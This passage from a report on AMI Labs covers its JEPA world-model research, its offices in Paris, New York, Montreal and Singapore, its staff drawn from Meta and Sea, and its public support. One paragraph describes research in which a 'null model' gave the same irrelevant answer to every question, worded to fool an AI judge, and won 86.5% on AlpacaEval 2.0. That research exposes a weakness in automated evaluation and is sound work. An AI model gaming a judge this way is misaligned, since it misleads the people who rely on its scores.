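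distance(*a*) = | predicted summary after *a* − summary of the goal photograph |

It tries many random sequences of actions, keeps the best, tries variations on those and repeats. The arm carries out only the first action before the system looks again and makes a new plan.

The researchers tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They mainly compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate human operators.

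| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 also planned faster than Nvidia's Cosmos model, which planned by generating video. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action, while Cosmos took four minutes. At Cosmos's rate, moving one cup would take over an hour.

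The researchers still did part of the planning themselves. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the robot holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and the system switched between goals on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Longer tasks are harder because small prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows quickly. Rabbat's first research under AMI's name addresses this problem.

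### How the three jobs differ

AMI has said little about who does what. The press release that Cathay Innovation published calls Xie "a leading researcher in visual representation learning", Fung "a pioneer in human-centered AI" and Rabbat "a leading researcher in world models", descriptions that cover their careers but not their duties at AMI.

Their titles and past work suggest that Xie oversees the science as a whole and knows most about the encoders, Rabbat leads prediction and planning, and Fung turns research into uses such as wearable assistants. Fung's role is the best supported because she described it herself. Xie's is the hardest to define because LeCun also sets the scientific direction. Rabbat's title could cover almost everything AMI does. The French Tech Journal inferred the reporting lines in its organisation chart from announcements and LinkedIn, so the chart isn't firm evidence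 of whether Rabbat reports to Xie.

Where researchers are based probably matters as much as their titles. Three of the researchers near Xie in New York had worked with him before. Sanghyun Woo and Bingyi Kang were his students or interns, and Jihan Yang worked with him on Cambrian-S. Two of VL-JEPA's lead authors, Delong Chen and Willy Chung, are in Paris with Fung.

### Counting the Meta alumni

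All six leaders named in March had worked at Meta, five of them at FAIR. Four came to AMI directly from Meta. The dates for Fung and Rabbat are inferred from the affiliations on their last FAIR papers.

| Leader | Part of Meta | Left Meta | Last main job before AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | FAIR, then chief AI scientist | End of 2025 | Meta |
| Solly | European business | December 2025 | Meta |
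| Fung | FAIR | Around the end of 2025 | Meta |
| Rabbat | FAIR | Between September 2025 and March 2026 | Meta |
| Xie | FAIR | By 2023 | Google DeepMind |
| LeBrun | FAIR | Late 2010s | Nabla |

"Six out of six" is correct, but it overstates the extent to which AMI's team left Meta together. LeBrun had been gone from Meta for about seven years, and Min Lin, the seventh leader, came from Sea.

The wider team was more mixed. In mid-2026 the French Tech Journal listed 27 people, and 14 of their biographies mentioned Meta. That count includes weak links, such as Woo's internship, and misses at least one strong one. David Fan was a core author of V-JEPA 2 at FAIR, but his biography does not mention Meta. Including him, 15 of the 27 people (56 per cent) had a link to Meta. None of the four people in Singapore had a stated link, so the share elsewhere was 15 of 23, or 65 per cent.

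Five of V-JEPA 2's 29 authors were known to have joined AMI by October 2026: LeCun, Rabbat, Fan, Matthew Muckley and Mahmoud Assran. Assran, the paper's first author, was the most recent to join.

### Meta as possible partner and rival

Meta did not invest in AMI, but The Decoder expected it to become a partner. A partnership would naturally focus on Meta's smart glasses, since Fung worked on assistants for such devices at FAIR.

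Meta has also kept working on JEPA without LeCun. On 8 October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, presented a robot world model with 8 billion parameters, the largest JEPA predictor to date. They trained versions of different sizes on 23 public datasets covering 12 kinds of robot, and found that prediction error fell along a regular curve as computing power increased, so developers can estimate a larger model's error before training it. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after picking up an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

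French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) mistakenly treated RoboJEPA as AMI's work and called its scaling result the company's "most exposed bet". RoboJEPA's authors listed affiliations with FAIR and three Canadian research institutions, and none listed AMI. The confusion is understandable because Assran was a senior author on RoboJEPA and the same article reported his move to AMI.

Meta released RoboJEPA's trained models and code, so AMI can build on them, but so can everyone else. RoboJEPA also shows that Meta could develop robot world models itself instead of buying them from its former chief scientist. Relations between the researchers look friendly. AMI's own H-JEPA paper thanks Zholus, RoboJEPA's first author, for advice on robot data.

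### What AMI published in 2026

On 7 July, Fung gave the first invited talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). She argued that AI agents need world models to act in the physical world, whether they advise a person or control a robot, and that language models learn about physics second-hand, from what people have written.

She supported the second point with test results. On DeepPhy, a test of physical reasoning, people scored 64.7 per cent and the best general model she showed, a version of Claude, scored 41.2 per cent. On PhysBench, people scored 95.9 per cent and the best vision-language model scored under 52 per cent. One of the models in the DeepPhy comparison was GPT-4o, which was two years old by then, so newer models may have narrowed the gap. Poor scores for language models are also not evidence for JEPA. Leiphone's account includes only one comparison between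 the two, on IntPhys 2, which tests the ability to judge whether events in a video are physically possible. JEPA models did better than the general models on that test but worse than people.

Leiphone credited Fung and LeCun's team with four models: V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VL-JEPA and LeWorldModel. At least V-JEPA 2 and VL-JEPA date from their time at Meta. *LeWorldModel* (March 2026) describes a 15-million-parameter model that learns directly from pixels and can plan up to 48 times faster than much larger systems. The model became the starting point for H-JEPA.

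Xie kept publishing through his university. In May, *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) described how to cut the training time of his group's image generator more than tenfold, partly by adding up the outputs of several encoder layers instead of using only the last. Xie listed his affiliation as New York University and did not include AMI.

At least two papers from October carried AMI's name. LeCun was an author of both, Rabbat of one, and Xie and Fung of neither. Young researchers did much of the work. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) had two equal first authors, both doctoral students. Wancong Zhang is a student of LeCun's at New York University who became an AMI intern in May, and Basile Terver is at AMI and the French institute Inria. LeCun and Randall Balestriero, a professor at Brown University, supervised. Only Rabbat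 gave AMI as his sole affiliation. The other four authors also listed a university or institute.

H-JEPA addresses the long tasks that V-JEPA 2 failed at. In its hardest navigation test, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The bottom level has to represent the position of every leg. The top level predicts further ahead, where leg positions are unpredictable, so it learns to drop them and keep the robot's place in the maze, which is enough to plan a route.

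The researchers tried to separate the two causes of the rise from 18 to 73 per cent, which were planning in stages and using different kinds of summary at different levels. When they kept the ordinary one-level planner but measured its distance from the goal in the top level's summaries, success reached only 22 per cent. An earlier design that plans in stages but uses the same kind of summary throughout achieved a little over half of H-JEPA's score. Most of the improvement therefore depended on combining the two.

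Adding a fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63 per cent. On a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, even three levels performed poorly, probably because the recordings were too short to train them. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a November follow-up that tested 30 trained H-JEPA models, found that planning still takes a lot of computing power and that a bad subgoal at the top level causes errors at every level below. H-JEPA has not controlled a physical robot, whereas Meta's RoboJEPA has moved real robot arms. The researchers instead compared H-JEPA's plans with recordings of people operating robot arms.

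The second paper, *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026), exposed a weakness in the idea behind JEPA. Leonardo Toso of Columbia University was the first author, and LeCun was the only one of the four authors to list AMI as an affiliation. They studied systems that fall over unless something keeps correcting them, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Small errors multiply in such systems, so if an error grows by 10 per cent per step, a tilt of one millimetre becomes almost 12 centimetres after 50 steps (1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117).

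They proved that JEPA training can perfectly satisfy its own objective while the encoder ignores the pole's tilt. Their proof uses an encoder that keeps only the stable parts of the system. Its predictions are exact, and its summaries vary enough to satisfy the usual safeguard against giving every input the same summary. If a controller relied on those summaries, its inputs would indicate that the system was settling down even as the pole fell.

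To fix this, they also train the model to reconstruct the actions taken over a short period from the summaries at its start and end, which it can't do if the encoder leaves out what those actions changed. Zhang and colleagues needed a similar requirement when they moved from simulations to videos of real robots, in which the room and lighting differed between recordings. Without it, the encoder captured the room and left out the robot, because the background was easier to predict than the moving arm, and the planner scored zero.

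## Why is the headquarters in Paris, and what is done there?

AMI Labs has its legal home, most of its management and a small research group in Paris. It established its legal home there first, in December 2025, when Fortune reported that the headquarters would follow in early 2026.

AMI's number in the French business register is 994 675 254. A French company keeps this number for life, so it stayed the same when PengyouCo became Advanced Machine Intelligence in January. *Pengyou* is Chinese for "friend", and AMI, pronounced "a-mee", is a nod to the French word for friend, according to Built In. AMI also applied to France's trademark office to protect its full name for software, business services and scientific research. This was its first trademark application, according to The French Tech Journal's *Trademark FR : 5202227*. A French trademark protects a name only in France.

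Because AMI's registered office is in France, French law governs its shares, votes and directors, and shareholder disputes would normally go to French courts. The location of the registered office doesn't determine where the researchers work or who employs them. The New York staff, for example, probably work for an American subsidiary.

AMI has not publicised the street address or floor space of its Paris office. Every French company has to declare a registered address, but many start-ups use their accountant's address or rent one, so AMI's registered address may not be where the laboratory is. The ten people the French Tech Journal listed in Paris in mid-2026 would fit on one floor of an ordinary office building.

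Those ten include LeBrun, Solly and both chiefs of staff, so AMI's contracts, budgets and negotiations with industrial partners are mostly handled in Paris. Christophe Tcheng and Felix Naepels, the heads of engineering and IT, are also based there. Research in Paris centres on Fung and her work on wearable assistants. AMI has also advertised Paris posts for researchers (AMI Labs' *AMI Scientist*) and engineers (AMI Labs' *AMI Engineer*), so it wants the office to do technical work as well as administration.

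### The reasons for Paris

LeCun has described AMI as both global and French. According to TechCrunch, he told MIT Technology Review that it would be a global company headquartered in Paris. In a Financial Times interview, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, he described a "worldwide" company that would have a strong connection to France. VKTR, a technology news site, reported that LeCun had been "explicit" that AMI was a European, and specifically French, project. LeBrun has not offered a well-known explanation for the choice of Paris, but he runs the company from there, which may explain it.

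The founders' backgrounds may also help explain the choice of Paris. LeCun grew up in France, earned an engineering diploma at ESIEE in Paris and received his doctorate in 1987 from what is now Sorbonne Université, according to his Dartmouth biography. LeBrun and Solly also studied in or near Paris.

Paris also has AI researchers to hire. FAIR's laboratory there trained many doctoral students jointly with French universities, and some of them went on to found companies. Guillaume Lample did his doctorate at FAIR Paris and Sorbonne Université before co-founding Mistral, the best-known French AI company. TechCrunch expected AMI's arrival to strengthen the city's reputation as an AI hub. So far, though, most of the experienced researchers AMI has recruited from FAIR are in New York and Montreal. AMI's Paris hires from FAIR are Fung and some younger researchers.

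French investors are another plausible reason for choosing Paris, though there is no evidence that their money led to the choice. The public investment bank Bpifrance took part in the seed round, as did the holding companies of the Dassault and Mulliez families, the advertising group Publicis and the telecommunications billionaire Xavier Niel, whom *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI* names among the notable backers. LeCun's team had chosen Paris by December, three months before the round closed, so the choice may have attracted the French money.

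France's research tax credit may also have been a reason to choose Paris, though the founders are not known to have cited it. It is worth 30 per cent of a company's eligible research costs up to €100 million a year. The work has to take place in Europe, so the salaries of researchers in New York don't count.

Commentators have mostly preferred a geopolitical explanation. Built In described AMI as a "third path" between the technology giants of the United States and China. Sacra's *AMI Labs non-US non-China AI alternative* argues that a European aerospace group, hospital system or public agency may find it easier to approve a supplier from Paris than one from California, because it also wants legal reassurance and some independence from foreign governments. Mistral has already sold private installations of its models to such customers.

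There is clearly a market for that, but a Paris headquarters only partly meets the demand. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, wherever the companies store it, and an office in New York could bring AMI under that jurisdiction. Two of its five lead investors, Greycroft and Bezos Expeditions, are American. A French hospital worried about this would need to ask where AMI runs its models and which AMI company signs the contract.

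LeCun's own argument about sovereignty depends less on where AMI is based. According to Built In, he considers open-source AI essential for countries that want technological independence. If AMI publishes a model and a hospital runs it on its own computers, AMI never receives the patient data, and it matters much less whether the developers were in Paris or New York.

### Doctoral students shared with French institutions

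Two of AMI's Paris researchers are writing doctoral theses at French public institutions. Basile Terver works with LeCun at both AMI and Inria, the national institute for computer science. Willy Chung is a second-year student at ISIR, the robotics institute of Sorbonne Université. He spent the first year and a half of his doctorate working on world models at Meta, according to the French Tech Journal.

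France has a standard scheme for doctorates of this kind, known as CIFRE. It works roughly as follows:

- The company hires the student, usually for three years, and pays the salary. The state gives the company a subsidy of €14,000 a year.
- The student registers at a university and has two supervisors, an academic and someone at the company, and divides the working week between the two places.
- The company and the public laboratory sign a contract that settles who owns any inventions and how long the company may hold back a publication.
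- The university awards the degree after outside examiners have read the thesis and questioned the student.

Terver's and Chung's contracts are not public, so they may have a different arrangement, but any arrangement would have to settle the same questions.

AMI gets inexpensive researchers who already know its methods, as well as a link to the laboratories where it will look for its next recruits. The student gets far more computing power than a university can usually offer. Terver is joint first author of H-JEPA, an unusually prominent role for a student at a billion-dollar company. According to the French Tech Journal, he was merging code for DROID, a collection of recordings of real robots, shortly before the paper's release in October.

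The student also takes a risk, because a company can change its plans before a thesis is finished. Chung had to change employer partway through his doctorate. The move was probably easy for him, since Fung, his co-author on VL-JEPA, was also leaving Meta for AMI. A student whose supervisor leaves for a company with no interest in the subject could lose the salary and the computers but still have to complete the thesis.

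AMI's promise to publish its research openly makes it a better partner than most companies, because doctoral students need publications to graduate and find their next job. Nabla's right to first access could still delay a student's paper on a medical model.

### Macron and the Next40

President Emmanuel Macron contacted LeCun before AMI existed as a company, sending him a WhatsApp message after the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that LeCun was leaving Meta. LeCun would not share the message with the newspaper, but hinted that Macron was pleased about the connection to France.

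By January, Macron had said he was proud LeCun had chosen Paris and added, "We will do everything we can to ensure his success from France." On 10 March, the day AMI announced its funding, he wrote on social media that LeCun was turning a new page in artificial intelligence, according to The Sun Daily. In these statements, as reported, he did not promise money, computing power or rule changes. Bpifrance gave more tangible support by investing in AMI, but the amount is not public.

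AMI received its next official recognition on 15 June 2026, when the economy ministry announced that the company had joined the Next40, which Boursorama's *IA* (2026) describes as a list of the 40 most innovative French start-ups. The government created the Next40 in 2019 as the top tier of the larger French Tech 120, and renews both lists regularly.

The label "most innovative" is generous. Past editions selected companies mainly on funds raised, or on revenue and revenue growth, because officials can check those figures more easily than they can judge an invention. AMI was six months old and had no product, so its €890 million seed round almost certainly earned it the place. The listing is good evidence that the French state considers AMI important, but it is not evidence that JEPA works.

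Companies on the list get a contact in the government's start-up agency who helps them deal with ministries, regulators, public buyers and the immigration authorities, but they get no cash prize. For AMI, the immigration help may be the most useful, since it recruits from a small international pool of specialists and France offers employees of innovative companies a residence permit of up to four years. The label could also reassure cautious industrial customers that AMI will still exist in a few years, though the billion dollars it has in the bank probably reassures them more.

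### What New York and Montreal are for

LeCun lives and works in New York. He teaches one class a year at New York University, TechCrunch reported, and Xie is also a professor there. A New York office lets both of them work for AMI while keeping their university posts, and helps AMI recruit from their research groups. AMI recruited Wancong Zhang, Terver's co-first author on H-JEPA, this way.

Li Jing, AMI's head of pretraining, is also based in New York. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from a huge amount of data before it is adapted to a particular task. Li previously worked at OpenAI and has a doctorate in physics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His New York colleagues include Xingyi Zhou, formerly of Meta and Google, and Bingyi Kang, best known for Depth Anything, a series of models that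 estimate how far away the objects in a picture are.

The Montreal office most likely exists because Rabbat was already there and knows the local researchers and students well from his years at FAIR and McGill. The only other person listed in Montreal in mid-2026 was Quentin Duval, an engineer who specialises in training large models on images and video without human labels. Although the office is very small, Rabbat is responsible for world models, which are supposed to be the focus of the whole company.

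The offices do work together. Zhang was in New York, Terver in Paris and Rabbat in Montreal when they worked on the H-JEPA paper.

### Is Paris really the centre?

C4 Ventures, one of AMI's investors, places the headquarters in Paris and "core teams" in the other three cities, while AMI calls itself a global company with four offices in its job advertisements. IO+ described Paris as both the headquarters and one of four research hubs, which is probably the most accurate description.

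The table shows how work was divided between Paris and the two North American offices in mid-2026, according to the French Tech Journal's staff list. LeCun appears under New York, although the list gives his location as both Paris and New York.

| Work | Paris | New York | Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and operations | LeBrun, Solly, two chiefs of staff | LeCun, director of operations | None listed |
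| Engineering management and IT | Tcheng, Naepels | None listed | None listed |
| Research leaders | Fung | Xie, Li Jing | Rabbat |
| Other researchers | Three, all doctoral students | Seven, none listed as students | Duval |

Paris is by far AMI's main centre of management, and a carmaker that wanted to sign a contract with the company would deal with people there. Most of the experienced researchers were in New York, as were the chairman who sets the scientific direction, the chief science officer and the head of pretraining. Fung was the only senior scientist listed in Paris. Her three research colleagues there were Terver, Chung and Delong Chen, who was still a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where Fung is a professor.

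The list is incomplete and could make Paris look weaker than it is, because it relies partly on LinkedIn, where some people update their profiles late or not at all. Job titles are also a poor measure of how much someone contributes to the research. A doctoral student who is first author of the company's main paper may matter more than a senior engineer who joined last month.

Even so, a few missing names would not put Paris ahead of New York, which has several more senior scientists. LeCun and Xie would be the hardest to move because they both have students and classes across the Atlantic.

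## What did AMI set up in Singapore, and what did it plan with universities there?

When AMI Labs announced its funding in March 2026, its Singapore office had four people in a WeWork coworking space on Robinson Road, in the financial district. These details come from an interview with LeCun in Singapore's Straits Times, which The Star in Malaysia reprinted.

AMI planned to expand the office from four people to 20 by March 2027. The newspaper introduced this figure with "ST understands", a phrase reporters use when they don't want to name their source, so it is a credible account of AMI's intentions but not a public promise.

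At first, the office would work with AMI's global team to do research and development and build AI infrastructure, meaning the computer systems and software for training models. Later, it would focus on transferring the technology to industrial partners and putting it to use. LeCun's example was a factory robot that receives an objective and works out how to accomplish it. The article did not give dates for either phase.

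A shared office suits the first phase better than the second. Researchers can train models using a data centre anywhere, but they would need a workshop or a partner's factory to test a robot.

### The reasons for Singapore

LeCun called Singapore "a very important location for us" because AMI had "quite a lot of links" there, it had partners there and elsewhere in Asia, and the talent pool was "great". He did not name the partners. LeBrun cited recruiting AI talent and being close to future clients, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *The ‘Maverick’ Founder*.

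The reason they share is recruitment, and the office's first hires support it. AMI had not named a customer in Singapore, so the clients are harder to identify. Samsung and Toyota's venture arm are plausible candidates for the second phase, because both invested in the seed round and belong to groups with large factories in Asia.

Two of the investors, Temasek and Sea, are from Singapore. Temasek is an investment company owned by the Singapore government, with stakes in local companies such as Singapore Airlines and a large portfolio abroad. Sea is a technology group best known for the online marketplace Shopee, and it also runs games and financial services businesses. LeCun said their investment was important for AMI, but The Star did not report how much either put in. They invested in the company as a whole, not specifically in its Singapore office.

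Temasek could help AMI in Singapore because it knows, and partly owns, many companies that might buy AMI's technology. Sea's contribution is clearer, because AMI's Singapore head came from Sea's research laboratory.

EDB, the government agency that attracts foreign companies to Singapore, also published a version of the interview on its website. That is useful publicity for both sides, but it is not evidence that AMI received a grant.

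### Min Lin and *Network in Network*

Min Lin heads the Singapore office, according to the French Tech Journal, and is one of the seven people named on AMI Labs' home page. Lin studied biology at Peking University and then earned a doctorate at the National University of Singapore (NUS), according to the journal's *Min Lin*.

Lin's best-known work, *Network in Network*, dates from that doctorate. The paper, written with Qiang Chen and Shuicheng Yan, came out in 2013 and appeared at a conference the following year. It changed two parts of the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. These networks slide a small filter across a picture and record how strongly each spot matches a pattern. Lin and colleagues replaced the simple filter with a tiny neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns and gives the paper its title.

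Their second change, global average pooling, was more influential. Earlier networks usually ended with layers that gave every number in the final grids its own adjustable weight for every output. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, had about 38 million weights in the first of these layers. With so many weights, a network can easily memorise its training pictures instead of learning what they have in common.

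*Network in Network* produces one grid for each category instead. Each number shows how much evidence there is for that category at one place in the picture. Suppose there are only two categories and the grids are three by three:

| "Cat" grid | "Dog" grid |
|---|---|
| 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 2 6 3 | 0 2 1 |
| 0 4 2 | 0 5 0 |

The network takes the average of each grid:

cat = 18 / 9 = 2

dog = 9 / 9 = 1

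It then turns the two averages into probabilities with the usual formula, in which *e* is about 2.718:

probability of cat = *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹) ≈ 0.73

The network's confidence that the picture shows a cat is therefore 73 per cent. An older kind of layer would need 36 weights to connect these 18 numbers to two outputs, whereas averaging needs none. If the cat moves to another part of the picture, the high numbers move with it and the average stays the same.

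So the average also discards the cat's position. This doesn't matter for naming what is in a photograph, but a robot that has to reach for an object needs to know where it is. Global average pooling became a standard part of image recognition networks, including ResNet, one of the most widely used designs of the following decade.

### Lin's years at Mila and Sea

The French Tech Journal's biography is less reliable on Lin's later career. It puts Lin at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, from 2015 to 2018, and at Sea from 2018 to 2024, but the publications point to later dates for both. ML Anthology's *Lin, Min* lists three 2019 papers with Mila researchers, two of them with Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio. Papers can appear a year or more after the work, but these suggest that Lin was still at Mila, or at least working closely with people there, after 2018.

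The evidence against Lin having left Sea in 2024 is stronger. Lin's profile on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face lists an affiliation with Sea AI Lab, Sea's research laboratory. dblp, a database of computer science papers, lists two preprints from January and February 2026 that Lin wrote with regular collaborators from Sea. Lin most likely stayed at Sea until shortly before joining AMI. Both publication databases mix up several researchers called Min Lin, so the co-authors are better evidence than the paper counts.

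Sea AI Lab describes its aim as understanding and creating intelligence "from first principles". Much of its work was on language models. Lin was the last author of the paper on Sailor2, a family of models for 14 South-East Asian languages. In comparisons across the region's languages, people or automatic judges preferred the largest Sailor2 model to OpenAI's GPT-4o about half the time.

Another of Lin's papers showed that such comparisons can be manipulated. Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, because paying people to do it is slow and expensive. Lin and colleagues built a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every question, worded to get high scores from the judging model. It achieved a win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular test of this kind. Lin's scepticism about such tests could help AMI, which will have to show that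 its own models understand the physical world.

Lin had also worked on world models before AMI existed. Two papers, from 2024 and 2025, concern models that keep learning while in use. This is difficult because a neural network trained only on its latest experience tends to forget what it learned earlier. For example, a robot that spends a week opening drawers may get worse at picking up cups. Lin studied the same problem at Mila, where two of the 2019 papers dealt with how to choose which old examples to retrain a network on. Lin's work on this problem is probably the most relevant to AMI, which wants its systems to have "persistent memory".

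### The other staff in Singapore

The table shows the five people known to have worked in the Singapore office by autumn 2026. The first four appear in the staff list that The French Tech Journal published in mid-2026, and the fifth in a later biography.

| Name | Post at AMI | Previous employer |
|---|---|---|
| Min Lin | Head of AMI Singapore | Sea |
| Xinyi Wan | Member of research staff | Sea |
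| Chao Du | Member of the technical staff | Sea, judging by his papers |
| Brian Li | Member of technical staff | ByteDance |
| Haoyi Li | Member of technical staff | Databricks |

Three of the five came from Sea, an AMI shareholder. Wan led engineering at Sea AI Lab after working at Google and on self-driving vehicles, according to French Tech Journal's *Xinyi Wan*. Du's AMI biography does not mention Sea, but a researcher named Chao Du wrote many papers there with Lin, including the two on world models, and co-wrote Sailor2 with Lin and Wan. This is very likely the same person.

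A small group of researchers who had worked together for years came to AMI from Sea AI Lab, much as researchers came from FAIR in the other three cities. The group is also linked to AMI's New York office through Bingyi Kang, who works there and wrote papers with Lin in 2022 and 2023.

Sea lost at least two senior people, and probably three, to AMI, in which it owns a small stake. If AMI succeeds, that stake could be worth far more than the cost of replacing them. Nabla also gave up an important person to AMI, but it announced what it got in return. Sea has not announced a comparable arrangement, so there is no basis for treating its investment as part of a deal over staff.

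Wan's past work fits the infrastructure part of the first phase especially well. Large models don't fit on one processor, so engineers often divide the layers among several, which pass their results along like workers on an assembly line. The processors at the end of the line have nothing to do until the first results reach them, and those at the start run out of work before the others finish. Engineers call this idle time a bubble. With *p* processors and a batch of data divided into *m* parts, the share of time that each processor wastes in a simple pipeline is:

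idle share = (*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1)

With four processors and eight parts, that is 3/11, or about 27 per cent. On a system that costs millions of dollars, about a quarter of the money would be wasted.

Wan, Lin and two colleagues found a way to fill the gaps. After a model makes a prediction, training works backwards through the layers to calculate how to correct them. The researchers split this calculation into two parts. The first produces results that the next processor needs, so it is done immediately. The second only affects the processor's own layers, so it can be delayed until the processor would otherwise be idle. Sea AI Lab calls this the first method to eliminate the gaps without changing the result of training. It works for any large model with many layers, so AMI could use it for a JEPA.

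The two people from outside Sea are Brian Li and Haoyi Li. Brian Li worked on multimodal and world models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and helped create LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA-Video, two open models that answer questions about images and video, according to French Tech Journal's *Org Chart*. Haoyi Li builds tools for other programmers. At the data company Databricks, he designed systems that automatically tested code on tens of thousands of processors, according to French Tech Journal's *Haoyi Li*. He once interned at Facebook, the only stated link between anyone in the Singapore office and Meta.

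### Progress towards 20 people

The mid-2026 staff list has the same number of people in Singapore as the Straits Times reported in March, but they may not be the same people. The French Tech Journal reported Wan's and Du's arrivals only after the funding round. If both joined after March and nobody left, the office had at least six people by the summer, and the list was missing two of them.

AMI was still recruiting in Singapore in mid-2026. Fast AI Jobs' *AMI Labs Software Engineer Jobs* (2026) lists an "AMI Engineer - Singapore" post from 30 June. The site gives the location as Paris, probably because it automatically fills in the company's headquarters.

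Five known names is far short of 20, but the true number is probably higher, because many of the biographies that the French Tech Journal added in the autumn omit where the person works. AMI also had until March 2027 to carry out the plan. Still, the small office would need to hire considerably faster to quadruple in size within a few months, so the target looked ambitious by December.

The known staff were all researchers and engineers, which fits the first phase. None had a job title involving customers or industrial partnerships, so the second phase had probably not begun.

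### What AMI planned with universities

LeCun told the Straits Times that AMI looked forward to "collaborating with universities, including in Singapore, on various research projects". The article did not name a university, a project or a sum of money.

He added that much of AMI's research would be open, which should make a collaboration easier to arrange, as it does with the doctoral students in France. On its home page, AMI makes a similar offer to "the global academic research community", again without naming any institution.

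No agreement between AMI and NUS, Nanyang Technological University (NTU) or A*STAR, the government's main research agency, was publicly known by early December 2026. News items in The French Tech Journal up to October include one about a partnership with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, but none about a partnership with a university in Singapore. The site's automatic summaries are unreliable, and one describes AMI as a robotics start-up in Zurich, but a large joint laboratory would have been hard to miss. A professor and an AMI researcher could easily have started a small project without announcing it.

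NUS has made a more specific agreement with another company, the chipmaker STMicroelectronics. In August 2026, the two opened a joint laboratory that will run for four years, according to Xinhua's *National University of Singapore, STMicroelectronics launch lab on edge AI* (2026). The laboratory works on AI that runs inside a device instead of in a distant data centre, including in robots and drones that have little power. This is close to AMI's interests, since Fung's wearable assistants face the same limits. The announcement gave the partners, subject and duration of the work, and AMI has not given any of these for Singapore.

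AMI could also start by sharing doctoral students, as it did in France. Singapore's Industrial Postgraduate Programme is similar to the French CIFRE scheme, but no AMI student is known to be on it. French Tech Journal's *AMI Labs Builds Its Next Research Bench Through Internships* reports that AMI's 2026 interns are in Paris and New York.

### Existing ties to NUS

AMI could build on its staff's existing ties at NUS. Wee Sun Lee, a computer science professor there, co-wrote both of Lin and Du's papers on world models and the February 2026 preprint. The programme of a 2025 research day at NUS included a paper by Lin and Kenji Kawaguchi, another professor there, on a faster way for neural networks to solve the equations used in physics.

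LeCun himself gave a public lecture at NUS in 2025, while he was still at Meta. Mohan Kankanhalli, the director of the university's AI institute, led the question-and-answer session, according to a Chinese transcript, Roger's Note's *NUS120 傑出講者系列* (2025). In 2024, Kankanhalli had published a paper with Lin and Du on making image generators treat groups of people more fairly.

These ties may be part of what LeCun meant by "links in Singapore". They all predate the March interview, and most predate AMI itself, so they can't count as results of its plan, but they make NUS the most likely first partner.

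### Public support for AI research

Kankanhalli was also deputy executive chairman of AI Singapore, a national programme that could help arrange a collaboration. The National Research Foundation, which funds much of the country's public research, launched the programme to bring research institutions together with start-ups and companies. The programme also trains AI engineers, according to NUS's *AI Engineer for AI Singapore (AI Talent Development)* (2026). AMI came to Singapore largely to recruit, so the training may be as valuable to it as the research.

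A university partner might also get access to computing power. In April 2026, the National Supercomputing Centre was recruiting specialists to help researchers run very large AI programs on its new supercomputer, according to A*STAR's *HPC AI Engineer, Frontier, NSCC* (2026). The advertisement mentioned national projects in health care, science and multimodal AI, which combines data such as text, images and sound. AMI's work on video fits the multimodal category. The centre would have to decide whether a project with a well-funded foreign company deserved time on a public machine.

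Direct funding would matter less to AMI. Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors* that the government's AI-for-Science programme supports eight research projects, including a S$10 million laboratory that uses AI to find recipes for new materials. AMI's seed round was about S$1.3 billion, or 130 times as much. But a S$10 million grant could pay for several years of students and equipment for the professor who works with AMI.

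Singapore has also put public money into language models, the kind of AI that LeCun criticises. The government set aside S$70 million for a national programme to build them, according to Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. One of the programme's two models, SEA-LION, serves the same region as Sea AI Lab's Sailor2. A*STAR develops the other, MERaLiON, and was updating it in 2026 to detect more than the words in South-East Asian speech, such as the speaker's tone, according to AAP's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment*. AMI's Singapore staff have the experience to contribute to such models, but AMI hired them for work that has little to do with the programme.

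LeCun praised Singapore's support for public research and said the country had "a good ecosystem". He also argued that governments should regulate AI products and leave research alone, because he doesn't consider research dangerous in itself. Singapore's approach is fairly close to this. The government describes its policy as practical and based on risk, and in January 2026 it published guidance for AI agents, which act with some independence. The guidance would affect AMI mainly in the second phase, when a factory might let one of AMI's models control a machine.

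Policy could still change. The government announced in its 2026 budget that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong would chair a new National AI Council. If the council decided to support robotics and other physical uses of AI as strongly as the state has supported language models, AMI and its potential university partners could apply for much more state support.

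## How many people did AMI have at the raise, and did it hire as planned?

AMI Labs has not published a headcount. Press reports suggest it had about a dozen employees when it announced its funding on 10 March 2026, and staff profiles collected by the French Tech Journal suggest it had roughly 50 by the end of October. If those figures are right, AMI hired at about the pace it had planned.

### The headcount in March

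The Decoder, citing AMI and the Financial Times, reported "about a dozen employees" across the four cities. IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026) reported a dozen researchers, which would exclude managers such as LeBrun and Solly. Sacra put the team at roughly 10. These are all round numbers, so the differences between them mean little.

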